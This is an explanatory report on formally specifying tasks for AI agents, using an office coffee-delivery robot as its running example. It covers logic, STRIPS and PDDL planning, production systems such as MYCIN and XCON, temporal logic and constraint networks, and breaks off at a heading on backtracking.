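# Formal task specification for general-purpose agents: logic, constraints and Markov decision processes, and where they fail

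## What is a formal task specification?

A formal task specification describes a task in a language whose every sentence has exactly one meaning. Everyday instructions can be ambiguous, so two sensible people can hear the same request and do different things. People who work in artificial intelligence, robotics and software engineering write tasks formally so that a program can compute what to do from the description and someone can check mechanically whether the result fits it. The classic languages are logical rules, constraints (conditions a solution must meet) and Markov decision processes, which model a task with states, actions, probabilities and numerical rewards.

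Formal task specification in AI grew out of the failures of hand-written programs. Geffner (2018) recounts in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* that the programs researchers wrote in the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail on cases they had not foreseen. After an impasse in the 1980s, more and more of the field turned to algorithms for well-defined mathematical tasks. Such an algorithm works on any problem stated in the right form, so much of the difficulty shifts to stating the problem.

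Suppose someone in an office tells a delivery robot, "Bring Dana a hot coffee before her ten o'clock meeting, and don't disturb anyone." A human assistant could do this easily, but anyone who tries to write the request formally will soon get stuck on "disturb". Knocking on a closed door probably counts and rolling quietly past a desk probably doesn't, but asking a colleague to move a chair could go either way. "Hot" is clearer, but coffee does not stop being hot at one particular temperature. The two demands may also conflict. If Dana is on the phone from 9:50 until her meeting starts, the robot may not be able to deliver the coffee on time without disturbing her. The speaker also left out whatever seemed too obvious to say, such as that the robot should not take a full cup from someone else's desk.

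### Agents, states and plans

*1.3 Agents Situated in Environments*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online AI textbook at artint.info, defines an *agent* as anything that couples perception, reasoning and action. This definition includes thermostats. The *environment* is everything outside the agent, which for the robot includes the corridors, the coffee machine and Dana. An agent's behaviour depends only on its prior knowledge, what it senses, its past experience, its goals and the actions available to it. A preference about cups therefore cannot affect what the robot does unless it changes at least one of these.

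A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, as detailed as the formalism allows. artint.info's *6.1 Representing States, Actions, and Goals* describes a robot much like the one in the office, which moves among four locations. Each state records features such as where the robot is, whether it has coffee and whether someone called Sam wants coffee. The choice of features limits what a specification can be about. With only these three, nobody could write a rule about hot coffee or telephone calls, because the states don't include temperatures or telephones.

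An *action* takes the agent from one state to another. In the simplest models, each action has a precondition, which determines the states where the agent can carry it out, and an effect, which determines the resulting state. The robot can pick up a cup only if it is next to the cup; afterwards, it is holding the cup.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, such as going to the kitchen, filling a cup, going to Dana's office and putting the cup down. If the kitchen door is locked, the plan fails at the first step. A *policy* avoids this problem by giving an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state, including those where the door is locked. But even with only 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4^100, or about 10^60, policies that pick one action per state (artint.info, *9.5 Decision Processes*).

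There are too many policies to search by hand when they number 10^60, so the search is left to a *solver*, a program that takes a formal description of a problem and computes its solution. Geffner contrasts solvers with learners, which must be trained on data or experience. A solver can handle any problem that fits its type of model, whatever the subject, without training. The drawback of this generality is that, for the models Geffner discusses, a solver that never misses a solution may need time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

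### The task, the specification and the method

A task specification is easily confused with the intended task and with the method for solving it. The *intended task* is what the person giving the task wants, including what they leave unsaid. The *specification* is the written description. The *method* is whatever the solver does to get from the description to a plan or a policy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* treats these as layers and gives the example of a phone app whose intention is to filter annoying calls from call centres. A specification for it might require the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update the list every so many days, look up each incoming number and refuse the call if the number is listed. Many algorithms could do this equally well. We judge a specification by the intention behind it and a system by its specification.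 So if a call centre gets through from a new number, the app still meets its specification, even though its owner is annoyed.

An AI representation typically specifies what a computer should compute and leaves open how to compute it (artint.info, *1.6 Designing Agents*). For example, one can specify that a robot should get coffee without giving detailed instructions for getting it. Adding a route, such as "take the east corridor, then the lift", makes a decision that could be left to the solver and may rule out a better route.

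Keeping the layers apart helps locate the cause of a failure. If Dana's coffee arrives cold because nobody wrote anything about temperature, the specification is at fault, and a better solver would not help. If the specification required 60 degrees and the solver returned a plan that could not achieve this under its own model, the solver has a bug. The model may also be wrong, for example if it allowed one minute for a lift that takes nine. A solver's input usually combines a model of the environment with a statement of what the person wants there, and the two need different repairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Raymond Turner's distinction that one corrects the model when it disagrees with the system, but corrects the system when it disagrees with the specification. A slow lift is therefore a reason to change the model, while a robot that barges into a meeting is a reason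 to change the robot, unless the specification allowed it.

To write down a task, a designer must first choose a language. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) isolates this step with a thought experiment. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who does whatever earns him the most reward. She conveys it through a reward function, a rule that gives a number for each step. The paper separates the question of what a task is from the question of which signal could express it to Bob, and treats reward as an answer only to the second. Alice may know every detail of the environment and think of her task in terms that Bob cannot represent, but she still has to convey it in numbers.

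A task can be defined in several reasonable ways. In a small grid with one goal square and one square on fire, the task is usually defined as reaching the goal as quickly as possible. Abel and colleagues object that this definition doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure, walking straight into the fire and standing still forever, though most people would care about the difference. They therefore consider richer definitions, in which a task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies from better to worse, or a ranking of trajectories (the sequences of events that a policy may produce). A ranking may be partial, leaving some pairs uncompared.

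Dana's coffee raises the same issue, because the instruction leaves open whether lukewarm coffee at five to ten is better than hot coffee at five past. If the task is specified as a goal, both are failures. If it is specified as a ranking, someone has to decide which is better or say that they are equally good. Even after Alice has settled such questions, the specification language may be unable to express the task. Abel and colleagues prove that no reward function of the standard kind can capture some tasks.

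Designers also use reward to help an agent learn a task, which mixes guidance for learning with the specification of the task itself. They sometimes give the agent extra points along the way, or "bread crumbs", so that it learns faster. Ten points for entering the kitchen might help the robot discover the coffee machine, though nobody in the office cares whether it enters the kitchen. Anyone reading the reward function later would have to work out which rewards reflect what the designers want and which only speed up training.

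### Sound and complete specifications

A specification can allow too much or too little. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) study autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal specification. Their definitions also apply to specifications that people write. Let *I* be the set of behaviours the person intends and *S* the set the specification allows.

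- The specification is *sound* if the person intends every behaviour that it admits: *S* ⊆ *I*.
- The specification is *complete* if it admits every behaviour that the person intends: *I* ⊆ *S*.

A correct specification is both, so *S* = *I*. A behaviour of a computer program is an input together with an output, while a behaviour of the robot is the whole sequence of events from its first movement to its last.

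One example comes from a standard set of programming exercises. The program receives a list of numbers and must return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Counting from zero, the right answer for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1, because the only drop is from 6 to 0. The formalisation a language model produced most often was complete but unsound, because it accepted every right answer and also accepted −1 for this list. Another formula required the answer to be the last position where the numbers drop and left out the −1 case. It rejected the right answer for every list without a drop, so it was sound but incomplete.

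Either property is worthless alone. A specification that admits everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound.

A first attempt at the office instruction might read, "at some moment before ten, a cup of coffee stands on Dana's desk." This specification is unsound because it allows cold coffee, stolen coffee and coffee delivered with a loud crash. It is also incomplete because it excludes handing Dana the cup in the corridor, which would have pleased her just as well. Fixing one of these faults can easily worsen the other. For example, a rule that the robot must never come within two metres of a person would prevent many disturbances, but it would also rule out every delivery in which Dana is sitting at her desk.

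artint.info has a case where the unsound reading is actually the safest one for the agent. A delivery robot that must take all the trash to the garbage can, and cannot tell trash from other things with certainty, can guarantee success only by taking everything. What the person left unspecified, the textbook observes, cannot be filled in arbitrarily.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". He calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. His example of an incomplete specification is for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty result always satisfies it. This report uses the terms as Dai and colleagues define them from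 here on, which makes that specification complete but unsound.

No program can establish soundness or completeness by itself. Both definitions compare the specification with *I*, and Dai and colleagues point out that only the user knows what *I* contains. A solver can often prove two formulas equivalent, but here *I* exists only in the user's mind. Lahiri likewise holds that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. He separates this problem from verification, which checks a system against an existing specification.

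Programs can still help check a specification. Given examples of right and wrong behaviour, a program can find that the specification rejects a right one or admits a wrong one. Automated testing of this kind exposed the gap that Lahiri's reviewers had missed. But a person has to judge which examples are right, and no finite number of examples covers every case. A program can also find that two formalisations disagree without being able to tell which one is correct. In one exercise that Dai and colleagues examined, the task was to determine whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. Formalisations in two different languages gave opposite answers when the second word was empty, a case the description doesn't cover. The disagreement shows exactly what needs deciding, but the user still has to decide it. A more capable program would make a better guess at what the user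 intended, but that guess would also need checking.

The definitions also assume that *I* exists, meaning that the person has a definite set of behaviours in mind. This assumption seems too strong. The person who sent the robot for coffee has probably never considered whether humming in the corridor counts as a disturbance, and may form a view only when asked.

### What "general-purpose" adds

The designers of a machine with one job can work through these difficulties before it ships. The textbook at artint.info describes a car-painting robot that always paints the same parts in the same factory. Its designers can spend months on the specification and test the result on the actual parts. The textbook's opposite extreme is a flexible agent that copes with arbitrary environments and accepts new tasks at run time. The designer of such an agent cannot list the tasks or the environments in advance.

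Researchers already test agents on a wide range of tasks. Hartmann and Koller (2024), in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, cover stacking blocks, crafting items in Minecraft, shopping online and fixing software bugs. They fit all of these into one formal scheme, with states, actions, transitions between states, observations (what the agent can perceive of the current state), a starting state and a goal. The goal, however, is a sentence or a question in ordinary language. One example asks for a music playlist with enough songs for today's entire workout, and the agent cannot tell what would satisfy the request until it finds out how long the workout is.

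A general solver is not yet a general-purpose agent. Geffner's solvers accept any problem written in their own language, but someone has to write the problem in that language first. A specification that works in one environment may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues show that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that suits them all, so whoever writes the reward function needs to know where the agent will be working. An office agent asked for coffee may face both problems if the person asking has never seen a formula and the kitchen is closed for repairs.

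## How do logical rules tell an agent what to do?

Someone who specifies a task in logic writes down the goal and facts about the world, and a program deduces from them what to do. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, proposed such a program, the advice taker, in his 1958 paper *Programs with Common Sense*. In one of his examples, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program is given sentences about where the man, his car and the airport are, and about what walking and driving achieve. It should deduce that he should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

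A progress report by McCarthy and Minsky describes the advice taker as a system that people would instruct in declarative as well as imperative sentences. An imperative sentence gives a command, such as "go to the kitchen", while a declarative sentence states a fact, such as "the coffee machine is in the kitchen". The command is useful once, but the fact helps with every later request for coffee, including requests nobody anticipated when entering it.

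McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished two tasks: representing the world so that the solution follows from the facts, and finding the solution. They concentrated on the first and isolated it by imagining a "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". A person gives this program a proof that some course of action will achieve the goal, and the program checks each step and acts if the proof holds. The program never has to search, so if no proof exists, the fault must lie in the facts that people have written down.

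### Situations and the actions that link them

McCarthy and Hayes wrote their facts in a language now called the *situation calculus*. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody could describe one completely, so users of the language state only some facts about it. A *fluent* is anything whose value can change between situations, such as whether it is raining or where the robot is. *result*(*p*, *σ*, *s*) is the situation that results when person *p* carries out action *σ* in situation *s*. Later authors usually write *do*(*a*, *s*) for the situation that results from action *a* in *s*, and *Poss*(*a*, *s*) for the statement that *a* is possible in *s*.

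In this notation, a rule about the coffee machine might read:

*RobotAt*(kitchen, *s*) → *Holding*(coffee, *do*(fill, *s*))

One example is the rule that if the robot is in the kitchen in situation *s*, it is holding coffee in the situation that results from filling a cup. The rule holds for every situation *s*, including those that never occur. The language has no special "current" situation, so a single sentence can compare several possible futures (Brachman and Levesque, 2005).

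A plan is a nest of actions that starts from the initial situation *S*₀:

*do*(put-down, *do*(go-to-office, *do*(fill, *do*(go-to-kitchen, *S*₀))))

To get a plan, one uses a theorem prover to show that there is a situation in which the coffee is in Dana's office. If the prover constructs such a situation, the situation's name lists the actions that lead to it. The actions are nested, and the innermost comes first.

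The situation calculus can also express partial instructions. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) describes Golog, a programming language built on it. A Golog program can contain fixed sequences of actions, but also open choices, such as "go to some kitchen, fill a cup there and go to Dana's office". The interpreter must find a sequence of actions that the program permits and the facts make possible. If the facts state that the nearest kitchen is locked, the interpreter chooses another. The designer can therefore fix the parts of the method that matter and leave the rest to the computer.

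### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes ran into trouble with an ordinary task, in which one person wants to talk to another, so he looks up her number in the telephone book and dials it. They wrote down seven premises, including that he has the book and a telephone, that she is at home, and that her number is in the book. These premises didn't prove that the two end up in conversation, because they didn't rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear or sends the other person out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding that the telephone and the other person stay where they are while he reads the book, but admitted that this was ad hoc.

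The *frame problem* is that a logical description of an action has to include what the action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes calculated that *n* actions and *m* fluents may require about *mn* such statements. An office robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents could need 1,000 of them, nearly all as obvious as "filling a cup does not move the lift".

These statements are also easy to get wrong. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) gives an example from an earlier planner by Cordell Green, which treated every task as a theorem to prove. The planner needed an axiom that an object stays where it is when the robot moves. This is false for a cup the robot is carrying, so the axiom has to exclude whatever the robot is holding and anything resting on it.

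The telephone example also illustrates the *qualification problem*, which is that nobody can list everything that could prevent an action from working. The page might be missing, the caller might be blind or the line might be dead. This differs from the frame problem, which arises even when every action works.

### The STRIPS assumption

Nilsson and Fikes designed STRIPS at the Stanford Research Institute as a planner for a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. They described it before they had finished programming it. They dealt with the frame problem by listing only the facts that an action changes and assuming that all the others stay the same.

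They described each action, which they called an *operator*, by its preconditions and effects. The effects are an *add list* of facts that become true and a *delete list* of facts that the planner can no longer rely on. The planner keeps a *world model*, a set of statements that it takes to be true at one moment. To apply an operator, it copies the model, removes the statements on the delete list and inserts those on the add list.

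Here is a small version of the coffee task with three operators. The robot can be in the lobby, the kitchen or Dana's office.

| Operator | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| go(*x*, *y*) | RobotAt(*x*) | RobotAt(*y*) | RobotAt(*x*) |
| fill | RobotAt(kitchen), HandEmpty | Holding(coffee) | HandEmpty |
| put-down(*x*) | RobotAt(*x*), Holding(coffee) | CoffeeAt(*x*), HandEmpty | Holding(coffee) |

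At the start, the world model contains RobotAt(lobby) and HandEmpty. The goal is CoffeeAt(office).

STRIPS compares the goal with the world model and looks for an operator that would reduce the difference, a strategy taken from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver. Only put-down(office) adds CoffeeAt(office). Its preconditions are that the robot is in the office and holding coffee. Neither is true yet, so both become subgoals.

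Suppose the planner takes "holding coffee" first. It needs the operator fill, which needs the robot to be in the kitchen, which go(lobby, kitchen) achieves. After filling the cup, the robot still has to reach the office. The finished plan has four steps:

1. go(lobby, kitchen)
2. fill
3. go(kitchen, office)
4. put-down(office)

After the second step, the model contains RobotAt(kitchen) and Holding(coffee). After the fourth, it contains RobotAt(office), HandEmpty and CoffeeAt(office), so the goal is true and the search stops.

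If the planner starts with "robot in the office", it sends the robot there without coffee, then to the kitchen to get some, and then back to the office. This plan also reaches the goal, but it takes five steps. Some search methods, such as trying all shorter plans before any longer one, always return the four-step plan in a problem like this.

Suppose the planner has worked out from the positions of a cup and a telephone that the cup is next to the telephone. When the robot moves the cup, this fact has to be removed from the model too, even though no delete list mentions it. Nilsson and Fikes therefore divided facts into primitive ones, such as positions, and derived ones. Each derived fact has a record of the primitive facts it depends on, and the planner checks that these are still in the model before using it. The deletion rules sometimes remove a statement that is still true, which Nilsson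 and Fikes accepted because they wanted to guarantee that an action would never make a consistent model contradictory.

The STRIPS assumption is a weak fit for the office robot because it holds only if nothing changes except through the robot's actions. If the designer adds Hot(coffee) to the add list of fill, the coffee in the model will stay hot through any number of trips, because no operator deletes the fact. A planner could then return a plan with a valid proof that the coffee arrives hot, even though Dana would get it cold. The model also can't represent Dana starting a telephone call, since that isn't one of the robot's actions.

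The present standard language for such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 for the first international planning competition. It keeps the STRIPS idea with a different syntax. The operator for filling a cup looks like this:

```
(:action fill
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (robot-at kitchen) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding coffee) (not (hand-empty))))
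```

The word "not" in the effect serves the same purpose as the delete list. A PDDL task has one file for the types of action available and another for the starting state and the goal, so a user can change the goal without editing the actions. Later versions of the language added numbers, durations and conditions on the whole course of a plan. The designer could use these to represent the coffee's falling temperature and a ten o'clock deadline, but would still have to notice that coffee cools and include it.

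### Reiter's successor-state axioms

STRIPS computes a new world model outside logic, with its own rules for copying and deleting. Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 how to keep descriptions similarly short within the situation calculus. His solution builds on an idea that Schubert, in *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, attributes to Andrew Haas. One states which actions could have produced a given change, instead of listing what each action leaves unchanged. If the robot is holding a cup in one situation but not in the next, then it must have put the cup down. From this, a theorem prover can work out that the robot keeps hold of the cup when it goes down the corridor, waits or opens a door, without a separate axiom for each of these actions.

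Reiter combined such statements with ordinary descriptions of effects to make a single axiom for each fluent. For holding an object *x*, the axiom is:

*Holding*(*x*, *do*(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = pickup(*x*) ∨ (*Holding*(*x*, *s*) ∧ *a* ≠ putdown(*x*))

The robot is holding *x* after an action if and only if the action was picking *x* up, or the robot was already holding *x* and the action was not putting it down. This kind of axiom is called a *successor-state axiom* because it determines a fluent's value in the next situation. With 20 actions and 50 fluents, the designer writes 50 of these and 20 preconditions, compared with up to 1,000 statements about what doesn't change.

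The "if and only if" depends on a strong assumption. Schubert's *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* explains that Reiter considered cases where the known effects cover all the ways the relevant changes can happen. Reiter called his approach "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)" in his paper's title. Suppose a designer later adds an action for handing the cup to Dana but forgets to revise the axiom for holding. The program can then prove that the robot is still holding the cup after Dana has taken it.

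Reasoning with successor-state axioms can also be slow. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, says they solve the representational side of the frame problem but not the inferential side. The axioms are short enough to write, but to find out whether the robot still has the cup after 100 actions, a program may have to apply the axiom for holding 100 times, and do the same for every other fact it needs.

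### If-then rules

Planning programs reason about what actions will achieve. A simpler kind of program skips this and stores advice about what to do when certain conditions hold. Mascardi and colleagues use the example of an agent that sells oranges. It has 1,000 oranges, a minimum price of 1 euro and a maximum of 2 euros, and it follows these rules:

- If there are enough oranges and the offer is at least the maximum price, accept and ship them.
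- If there are too few oranges, or the offer is no more than the minimum price, refuse.
- If there are enough oranges and the offer is between the two prices, propose the average of the offer and the maximum.

If a buyer offers 1.40 euros, the agent counters with 1.70. It needs no model of buyers and doesn't predict their reactions, because whoever wrote the rules has already done that thinking.

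A program that works this way is a *production system*. It has a set of rules, a *working memory* that holds the facts of the current case, and an interpreter that runs in cycles. In each cycle, the interpreter compares the conditions of the rules with working memory, picks one rule that matches, and carries out its action. The action usually changes working memory, so different rules may match in the next cycle.

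Exactly one of the seller's rules fits any offer, but this is hard to maintain in a larger system. The office robot might have one rule to knock if it is holding coffee and the time is nearly ten, and another to wait if Dana is on the telephone. At 9:55, both may fit. The interpreter then needs a method of *conflict resolution*, such as choosing the rule that comes first in the list, has the most conditions, or matches the newest fact. None of these methods depends on whether Dana would rather have her coffee or be left undisturbed, so they don't settle which instruction matters more.

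An interpreter can run the rules in either direction. In *forward chaining*, it starts with the facts and draws whatever conclusions the rules allow. From "Dana is on the phone", it might conclude that she is busy, then that a knock would disturb her, and then that the robot should wait. In *backward chaining*, it starts with a question, such as whether a knock would disturb Dana. It finds a rule with that conclusion, treats the rule's conditions as new questions, and continues until it reaches facts it has or can ask for. Backward chaining suits a consultation because the program asks only for facts relevant to the question.

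### MYCIN

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed MYCIN, a production system that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983) describes a consultation in which the program asks for the patient's name, sex and age, then for suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results. It then recommends a course of antibiotics and can explain its reasoning, so that the physician can decide whether to accept the recommendation. The physician answers in single words or standard phrases, so the program does not have to interpret free English.

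MYCIN mostly used backward chaining. To establish the identity of an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about identity. One well-known rule reads roughly as follows:

- IF the organism stains gram-positive, and it has the shape of a coccus (a sphere), and it grows in chains,
- THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how strongly evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. Certainty factors are not probabilities. Suppose the laboratory is sure about the stain and the shape, which each get a 1, but the physician gives the growth in chains only 0.8. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values, since a chain of conditions joined by "and" is only as strong as its weakest condition. It then multiplies by the strength of the rule:

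0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Suppose another rule supports streptococcus with a factor of 0.4. For two positive factors *x* and *y*, the combined value is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), which here gives:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736

The second rule closes 40% of the gap between the first value and full certainty. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, and further support can't raise it above 1. But the formula treats the two rules as independent evidence, so if both depend on the same laboratory slide, the slide is counted twice.

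*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu et al., 1979) tested MYCIN's recommendations on ten cases of meningitis. Each case had ten treatments to compare: MYCIN's, the one the patient had received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged the treatments without knowing which one came from a computer. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty specialists.

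With ten cases and eight judges, each prescriber received 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two, too small a margin to conclude that it prescribed better. The test does show that if-then rules could match specialists at choosing drugs for one disease when everyone worked from the same written information. It also shows that the rules had no agreed right answer to encode, since the judges rejected more than a third of even the best specialist's treatments.

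### Why rule systems were hard to extend

MYCIN never went into routine use. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell the program to doctors, and some said it would be if someone kept it up to date with new tests, drugs and diseases. For instance, physicians came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so a user who typed in the name of the bacterium that causes it would get the reply "unrecognized response".

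The best-known example of large-scale upkeep is R1, also called XCON, which John McDermott developed for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. A customer's order was a list of parts, and XCON worked forward from it to determine what was missing and how everything should fit together. Digital used the system every day and kept introducing new products. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that after seven years it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. They considered its performance satisfactory, but it was becoming increasingly hard to change.

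Part of the difficulty is that rules interact. A new rule can match a case that an old rule used to handle, and conflict resolution may then choose the new one. The new rule can also add a fact to working memory that triggers a third rule. So although each rule looks independent and can in principle be added without reading the others, a person who edits one rule among thousands has to know which others the change might affect.

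A second cause is that an if-then rule captures a fact for only one purpose. McCarthy's example is that two objects often make a noise when they collide. Someone who knows this can use it to make a noise, avoid one, explain one or work out why there wasn't one. An if-then rule would contain the fact only as part of a specific procedure. A rule that the office robot should lower cups slowly would stop it from banging one down on Dana's desk, but wouldn't stop it from slamming the door. The designer would need separate rules for doors and chairs.

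Such a system can fail without warning outside its subject. When a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy observes that the drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. Cholera kills through fluid loss, which MYCIN's rules did not cover. Its variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Its rules gave a treatment for a set of findings but did not predict what would happen to the patient, so it could not have detected that the treatment was too slow.

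MYCIN was still useful because a physician supplied the common sense. The physician would know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. McCarthy thought it unclear whether a program like MYCIN needed common sense. An office robot seems more likely to need it, since nobody checks each of its actions beforehand.

One response was to develop logics in which new facts can overturn old conclusions. In ordinary logic, adding statements never invalidates a conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. If you know that McCarthy has a car, you may conclude that you can ask him for a ride, then drop the idea when you hear the car is being repaired. McCarthy's own method, *circumscription*, assumes that a property applies to as few things as the known facts allow. A designer could state that the robot may enter any room that isn't an exception, and later add that rooms with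 a meeting in progress are exceptions, without editing the original statement. This makes exceptions easier to add, but someone still has to think of them.

### Rules about the whole course of events

The STRIPS coffee plan had a more basic problem than cold coffee, because its goal was a condition on the final state, while "don't disturb anyone" applies to everything the robot does along the way. A robot that shouts in the corridor before putting down the cup ends in the same state as one that stays quiet throughout.

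*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for statements about whole sequences of states. Its basic ideas come from philosophical work on tense. McCarthy and Hayes had already borrowed four operators from the philosopher Arthur Prior: F for "in some future situation", G for "in all future situations", and P and H for the same two claims about past situations. Amir Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) brought this kind of logic into computer science as a way to reason about programs that keep running, such as operating systems, where the final output matters less than what happens along the way.

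Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, give the standard definitions. An LTL formula starts from simple propositions that are true or false at each step, such as *delivered* or *disturbing*. A *run* is an infinite sequence of steps, each with the set of propositions that are true at that step. If a task ends, one can treat the last state as repeating forever. Besides the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), the language has operators for time:

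- ○φ ("next") is true at a step if φ is true at the following step.
- ψ U φ ("until") is true if φ is true now or at some later step, and ψ is true at every step before that.
- ◇φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
- □φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later step.

"Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually (not φ)". A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first step.

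The office instruction, without its deadline, becomes:

◇*delivered* ∧ □¬*disturbing*

Suppose the robot waits outside while Dana is on the telephone and brings in the coffee when she hangs up. *Delivered* becomes true at some step and *disturbing* is never true, so the run satisfies the formula. If the robot knocks during the call, *disturbing* is true at one step, and the run violates the formula whatever the robot does afterwards. If the robot waits outside forever, it disturbs no one but never delivers the coffee, so the first half of the formula is false.

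An observer can detect a disturbance as soon as it happens, but can't conclude after any finite wait that the coffee will never come. Computer scientists call the first kind of requirement a *safety* property and the second a *liveness* property. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a robot that delivers the coffee a week late still satisfies the formula. To include the meeting, one can write the first half as ◇(*delivered* ∧ *before-ten*), which requires that at some moment before ten o'clock the coffee is there.

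The second half forbids the robot from ever disturbing anyone again, even if someone asks it next week to wake a colleague who has fallen asleep at his desk. The speaker probably meant only the coffee trip. The formula ¬*disturbing* U *delivered* prohibits disturbances at every step before the delivery, but not at the delivery step itself, so the robot could slam the cup down. The formula (¬*disturbing*) U (*delivered* ∧ ¬*disturbing*) prohibits disturbances at that step too.

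The order of the operators also matters. Sakçak and colleagues consider a robot that has to work out its position from landmarks. "Eventually always localised" (◇□) means that from some moment on, the robot always knows where it is. "Always eventually localised" (□◇) means that however often the robot gets lost, it later finds its position again. Someone who asks for a robot that "keeps track of where it is" could mean either.

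"Until" is similarly easy to misuse. A designer might tell the robot to stay out of the office until Dana's call is over, and write ¬*enter* U *call-over*. If the call never ends, this formula is false even if the robot stays outside forever, because "until" requires its second part to come true at some point. The weaker operator "unless" (W) drops this requirement, so a robot that stays outside during an endless call satisfies ¬*enter* W *call-over*.

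A planner can use such a formula by tracking what remains to be satisfied. For the coffee task, it needs to remember only whether the coffee has arrived and whether the robot has disturbed anyone. This is possible even in STRIPS if the designer puts a fact, Disturbed, on the add list of every action that disturbs someone and on no delete list. The goal then requires the coffee to be in the office and Disturbed to be false. Either way, the designer has to decide which actions disturb people. LTL defines "never" exactly, but it takes the truth of *disturbing* at each step as given.

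## How do constraints describe a task?

A constraint satisfaction problem describes a task as a set of choices and the conditions they must meet together. It has three parts:

- *Variables* are the things to decide.
- Each variable has a *domain*, the list of values it can take.
- *Constraints* determine which combinations of values are acceptable.

A solution gives every variable a value from its domain so that all the constraints hold at once.

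Take the last leg of the coffee delivery. The robot is in the kitchen, and it remains to decide when it leaves and which way it goes. It can leave at 9:40 or 9:50. The corridor takes 5 minutes and a detour takes 15. The coffee is ready at 9:45, and the robot must arrive before 10:00. As a constraint satisfaction problem, this becomes:

- *departure* ∈ {9:40, 9:50}
- *route* ∈ {corridor, detour}
- *departure* ≥ 9:45
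- *departure* + *travel-time*(*route*) < 10:00

There is no coffee to take at 9:40. A robot that leaves at 9:50 and takes the detour arrives at 10:05. The only solution is to leave at 9:50 and take the corridor, which gets the coffee to Dana at 9:55.

The deadline constraint contains no instruction, so a solver can use it to find a route for a given departure time, find the latest departure for a given route, or show that no delivery is possible. An if-then rule for the same case, such as "if it is 9:50, take the corridor", gives only the route for one departure time. If the office opens a second corridor, the designer can add a value to a domain without changing the constraints. McCarthy's complaint that each if-then rule captures a fact for only one purpose therefore applies much less to constraints.

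*Consistency in Networks of Relations* (Mackworth, 1977) treats the task as a request for a constructive proof that values satisfying the constraints exist. A solver therefore has to produce the values, and showing that they exist is not enough.

### Networks of constraints

The formal study of constraints began with the problem of recognising things in pictures. In *Networks of Constraints*, Montanari (1974) wanted to reduce how much a program has to search to recognise, say, a face. Once the program has found an ear, the mouth can only be in a certain part of the picture. Finding an eye also limits where the mouth can be, so the program only has to search where the two regions overlap. Even a nose that the program hasn't found yet can help, because the ear limits where the nose can be, which in turn limits where the mouth can be.

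Montanari represented each constraint as the set of pairs of values it allows, and a whole task as a network in which constraints link the variables. Using pairs saves memory. With 20 variables of 1,000 values each, which he considered realistic for pictures, recording whether each full combination is allowed would take 10^60 bits, while separate tables for every pair of variables take about 400 million bits.

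Some conditions can't be broken down into constraints on pairs of variables. Suppose three colleagues want coffee, the robot has two cups, and a variable for each colleague records whether they get one. The robot can serve any two of them but not all three. No constraint on two of these variables can exclude serving all three without also excluding an acceptable case. *Constraint Networks*, a textbook chapter, points out that any set of constraints can still be translated into constraints on pairs. A common way is to add a variable, which here would be the list of people who get a cup.

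### Backtracking

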